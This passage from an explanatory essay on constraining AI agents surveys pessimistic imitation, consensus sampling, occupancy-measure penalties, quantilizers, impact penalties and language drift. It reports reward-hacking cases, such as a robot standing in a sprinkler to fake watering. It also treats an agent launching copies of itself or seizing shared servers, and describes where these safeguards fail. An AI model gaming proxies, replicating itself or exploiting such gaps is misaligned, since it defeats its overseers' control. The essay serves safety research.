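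This agent relies on a measure of similarity and assumes that what is right in one situation is roughly right in similar ones. A poor measure could leave the agent confident when it should ask, since launching a copy of itself looks a lot like installing software on a second machine. Learning also slows sharply as situations become more complicated. Total reward lost over T steps grows at most like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million steps, ignoring constants, this bound is about 32,000 with one dimension and 530,000 with ten.

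### Approximating pessimism with several models

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody knew a practical way to approximate the pessimistic imitator, and no direct solution seems to have appeared since. The closest method is *consensus sampling*, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed for combining several trained models when some may be unsafe. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and checks what probability every model gives it. It then accepts the output with probability

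(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities),

where s is the number of models that the designers assume are safe. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models.

With s = 1 and R = 1, the method follows the pessimistic imitator's rule, except that it abstains instead of asking, so it reproduces the bottom row of the table above. With s = 2, it would add servers 30% of the time, drop requests 20% of the time and abstain the other 50%. Allowing three attempts (R = 3) cuts abstention to 12.5%, and the method still never launches copies.

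Taking the lowest probability over a few models is practical, but it is hard to find a set of models that includes every plausible account of the human. Cohen and colleagues consider training an ensemble, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers the important possibilities. Networks trained on the same records may all miss the same possibilities, and if all of them resembled model C, the lowest probability they gave to launching copies would be close to model C's.

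Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image generator. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling returned no unsafe images, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. This was an easy test, because the two safe sources were the same model and agreed perfectly. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap so little on long answers that the method would nearly always abstain.

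A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes abstention by changing the models' weights after failed attempts. That makes the method more useful for ordinary requests, but abstaining may be the right result for an unprecedented act.

### Constraining the states an agent reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues keep the base policy but penalize differences in occupancy measure instead of differences in the choice at each step. Besides the insulin task, they tested this in four other settings:

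- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered.
- In RLHF, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward.

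The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
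| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Occupancy penalties did better in all four settings where the two approaches differ. The approaches are equivalent in RLHF, because the model gives one response to each prompt and that response doesn't affect the next prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

These figures are medians of five runs, each at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Designers of a real system couldn't choose the strength this way, because they wouldn't know the true reward. Results also depended on what counted as a state. Comparing states without actions gave the best pandemic score, −10.24 with KL, but in traffic the same comparison with χ² scored −2.18 thousand, hardly better than the base policy.

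The last column uses the *chi-squared divergence*,

χ²(π‖ρ) = average under π of π/ρ, minus 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² penalizes very unlikely choices much more heavily. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from ρ and a χ² divergence of 99. In the familiar surge, an agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats can pick a dangerous plan 38% of the time, but one with a χ² budget of 99 can do so only about 1% of the time. Under the flat prior, the same χ² budget allows an agent to always pick one of the ten dangerous plans, since this gives a divergence of exactly 99, so switching to χ² doesn't make up for an uninformative prior.

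Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. If the agent does nothing the base policy would never do, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ),

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. At r = 0.9 and χ² = 99, the proxy reward must rise by more than 4.3 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement. The guarantee suggests a penalty strength proportional to √(1 − r²), which depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward and not on the prior's entropy.

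None of this helps much if the agent starts in a novel state. The base policy starts there too, so the penalty depends, as in Kosoy's version, on a model's prediction of what humans would do next. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a network to distinguish the agent's states from the base policy's, which requires running the base policy. This is easy in a simulator, but running a flat base policy on a live service during a surge means trying plans at random.

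Designers could instead compare a few measurements that keep their meaning in new situations. In engineers' records, for example, other services' error rates might nearly always stay below 1%, however heavy the traffic. A constraint on those error rates would discourage seizing shared servers even in an unprecedented surge. But it would protect only what the designers chose to measure, and they may leave out the same things they left out of U.

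### Tightening the constraint where entropy is high

A simpler idea is to strengthen the penalty where the prior is spread out, the reverse of what Vassoyan and colleagues did for addition. The argument for it here is inferred from the formulas, not from experiments.

Suppose λ rises with the prior's entropy H, as a share of the maximum:

λ = 0.1 + 1.32 · H/H_max.

At maximum entropy, λ is 1.42, which keeps the dangerous plans at 2% under the flat prior. The table adds two cases. In a routine incident, engineers nearly always use one of two ordinary plans, each about half the time. In the last case, the model wrongly puts 99% on a single dangerous plan and spreads the rest evenly. Dangerous plans still have U = 1 and the others have U = 0. The last column compares two other plans that are equally likely under ρ and differ in U by 0.5.

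| Prior | λ | Chance of a dangerous plan | Odds in favor of the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine incident | 0.23 | 0.007% | 8.6 to 1 |
| Familiar surge | 1.42 | 0.0002% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Flat | 1.42 | 2.0% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.12 | more than 99.99% | 57 to 1 |

The rule works well for the routine incident, where the agent can still choose the better of two ordinary plans. In the familiar surge, the prior is informative but its entropy is nearly maximal, so the rule wastes that information and gives the agent almost the same λ as under the flat prior.

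Under the flat prior, tightening λ or q can't bring the risk below 1%, because even a random choice carries that risk. A KL penalty toward a uniform policy is only an entropy bonus, as *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) also notes for imitation learning.

If the model is confidently wrong, the rule relaxes the penalty where the prior is worst. Even an infinite λ would leave the agent choosing the dangerous plan 99% of the time. Disagreement between models would be a better signal than entropy. In the familiar surge, good models would agree that 990 plans are acceptable and ten are not, so a pessimistic imitator could act without asking. The imitator would still fail if every model confidently made the same mistake.

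### Building a prior for acts without precedent

Designers could also supply the missing information. In the unprecedented surge, they might show the 1,000 plans to experienced engineers and make each rejected plan 10,000 times less likely in the prior than each accepted one. If the engineers reject only the ten dangerous plans, those ten have a total prior probability of about one in a million, as in the familiar surge. At λ = 0.1, the agent then picks a dangerous plan 2.2% of the time instead of 99.6%.

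If the engineers miss just one of the ten, the figure rises to 96%, because the agent concentrates on that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick a dangerous plan about 10% of the time, since it can make the missed plan at most 100 times as likely as it is under ρ. Reviewers are most likely to miss plans whose harm is hard to see, and U doesn't penalize those plans either.

An *impact penalty* avoids the need for a person to judge every plan. It gives each action a number, I(a), for how much the action changes the world. One version measures how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Launching copies would score high because extra copies help with nearly any goal, and this holds even though no human has ever copied themselves. Designers could then set

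ρ(a) ∝ exp(−β · I(a)),

where a larger β makes high-impact actions rarer. With a KL penalty, the best policy becomes

π\*(a) ∝ exp( (U(a) − λβ · I(a)) / λ ).

This is the policy of an agent with an entropy bonus and the utility U − λβI, so nothing in the formula comes from human behavior. Suppose dangerous plans score 1 on impact and ordinary plans 0. Making each dangerous plan 10,000 times rarer requires β = 9.2, and at λ = 0.1 this subtracts 0.92 from its utility. The agent will still prefer a dangerous plan if the plan adds much more than 0.92 to U. A quantilizer doesn't trade impact against utility in this way, so its limit of 1/q holds however high a plan's utility is.

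In both designs, safety comes from the new judgments or the impact measure. The bound k/q still holds, but k is now the average hidden harm of actions drawn from the constructed prior. Nobody has acted that way, so no record shows that k is small. Designers could draw plans from the prior and have people check them in a simulator. If 1,000 plans turn out harmless, the designers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the prior's plans are harmful. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then still have up to a 30% risk of choosing a harmful plan. Limiting that risk to 0.01%, as in the familiar surge, would take about three million harmless plans.

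Human judgments are still better than an arbitrary flat prior, because people can reason about actions they have never taken. The pessimistic imitator also gets such judgments when it asks for help, and it has the advantage of asking about the situation it is in.

### The cost in performance

An anchor that keeps an agent from harmful acts no human would choose also keeps it from useful ones. If people would find a brilliant solution once in ten billion attempts, using it every time takes 23 nats of KL divergence, the same as an equally rare disaster would. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit on superhuman performance and aim for an agent well above human level that is not catastrophic.

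Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a related result about language models trained on tasks with checkable answers. They define *language drift* as KL(human‖model), averaged over prompts, where the model's output includes its written reasoning. They show that whatever limit developers put on drift, some looser limit permits a higher expected reward. The best policy always gives the answer most likely to be correct, but human language gives every other answer some probability, so that policy's drift is infinite.

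For example, suppose people answer a question correctly 30% of the time and otherwise give one particular wrong answer. A model that is right 90% of the time has a drift of 1.0 nats. The drift is 2.6 nats at 99% and 4.2 at 99.9%, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

An ordinary KL penalty measures divergence in the other direction, KL(model‖human). A model that is always right then has a divergence of only log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, so a finite limit on divergence can permit perfect answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every KL constraint reduces reward, or how steep the trade-off is. Sullivan and Koller suspect that some tasks need very little drift. They didn't test the theorem, but they cite DeepSeek-R1's developers, who found that penalizing mixed languages made the model's reasoning easier to read and its performance worse.

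Their experiments suggest where drift arises. They trained three small models on grade-school math, once with reinforcement learning and once on written solutions. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they had other models guess each model's final answer from part of its reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve hardly any of the problems before training, reinforcement learning produced reasoning that was harder to follow than training on written solutions did. For Qwen, which could already solve about 60%, there was almost no difference. This is limited evidence, from small models and one dataset, but it suggests that limits on drift may reduce performance the most on tasks that are new to the base model.
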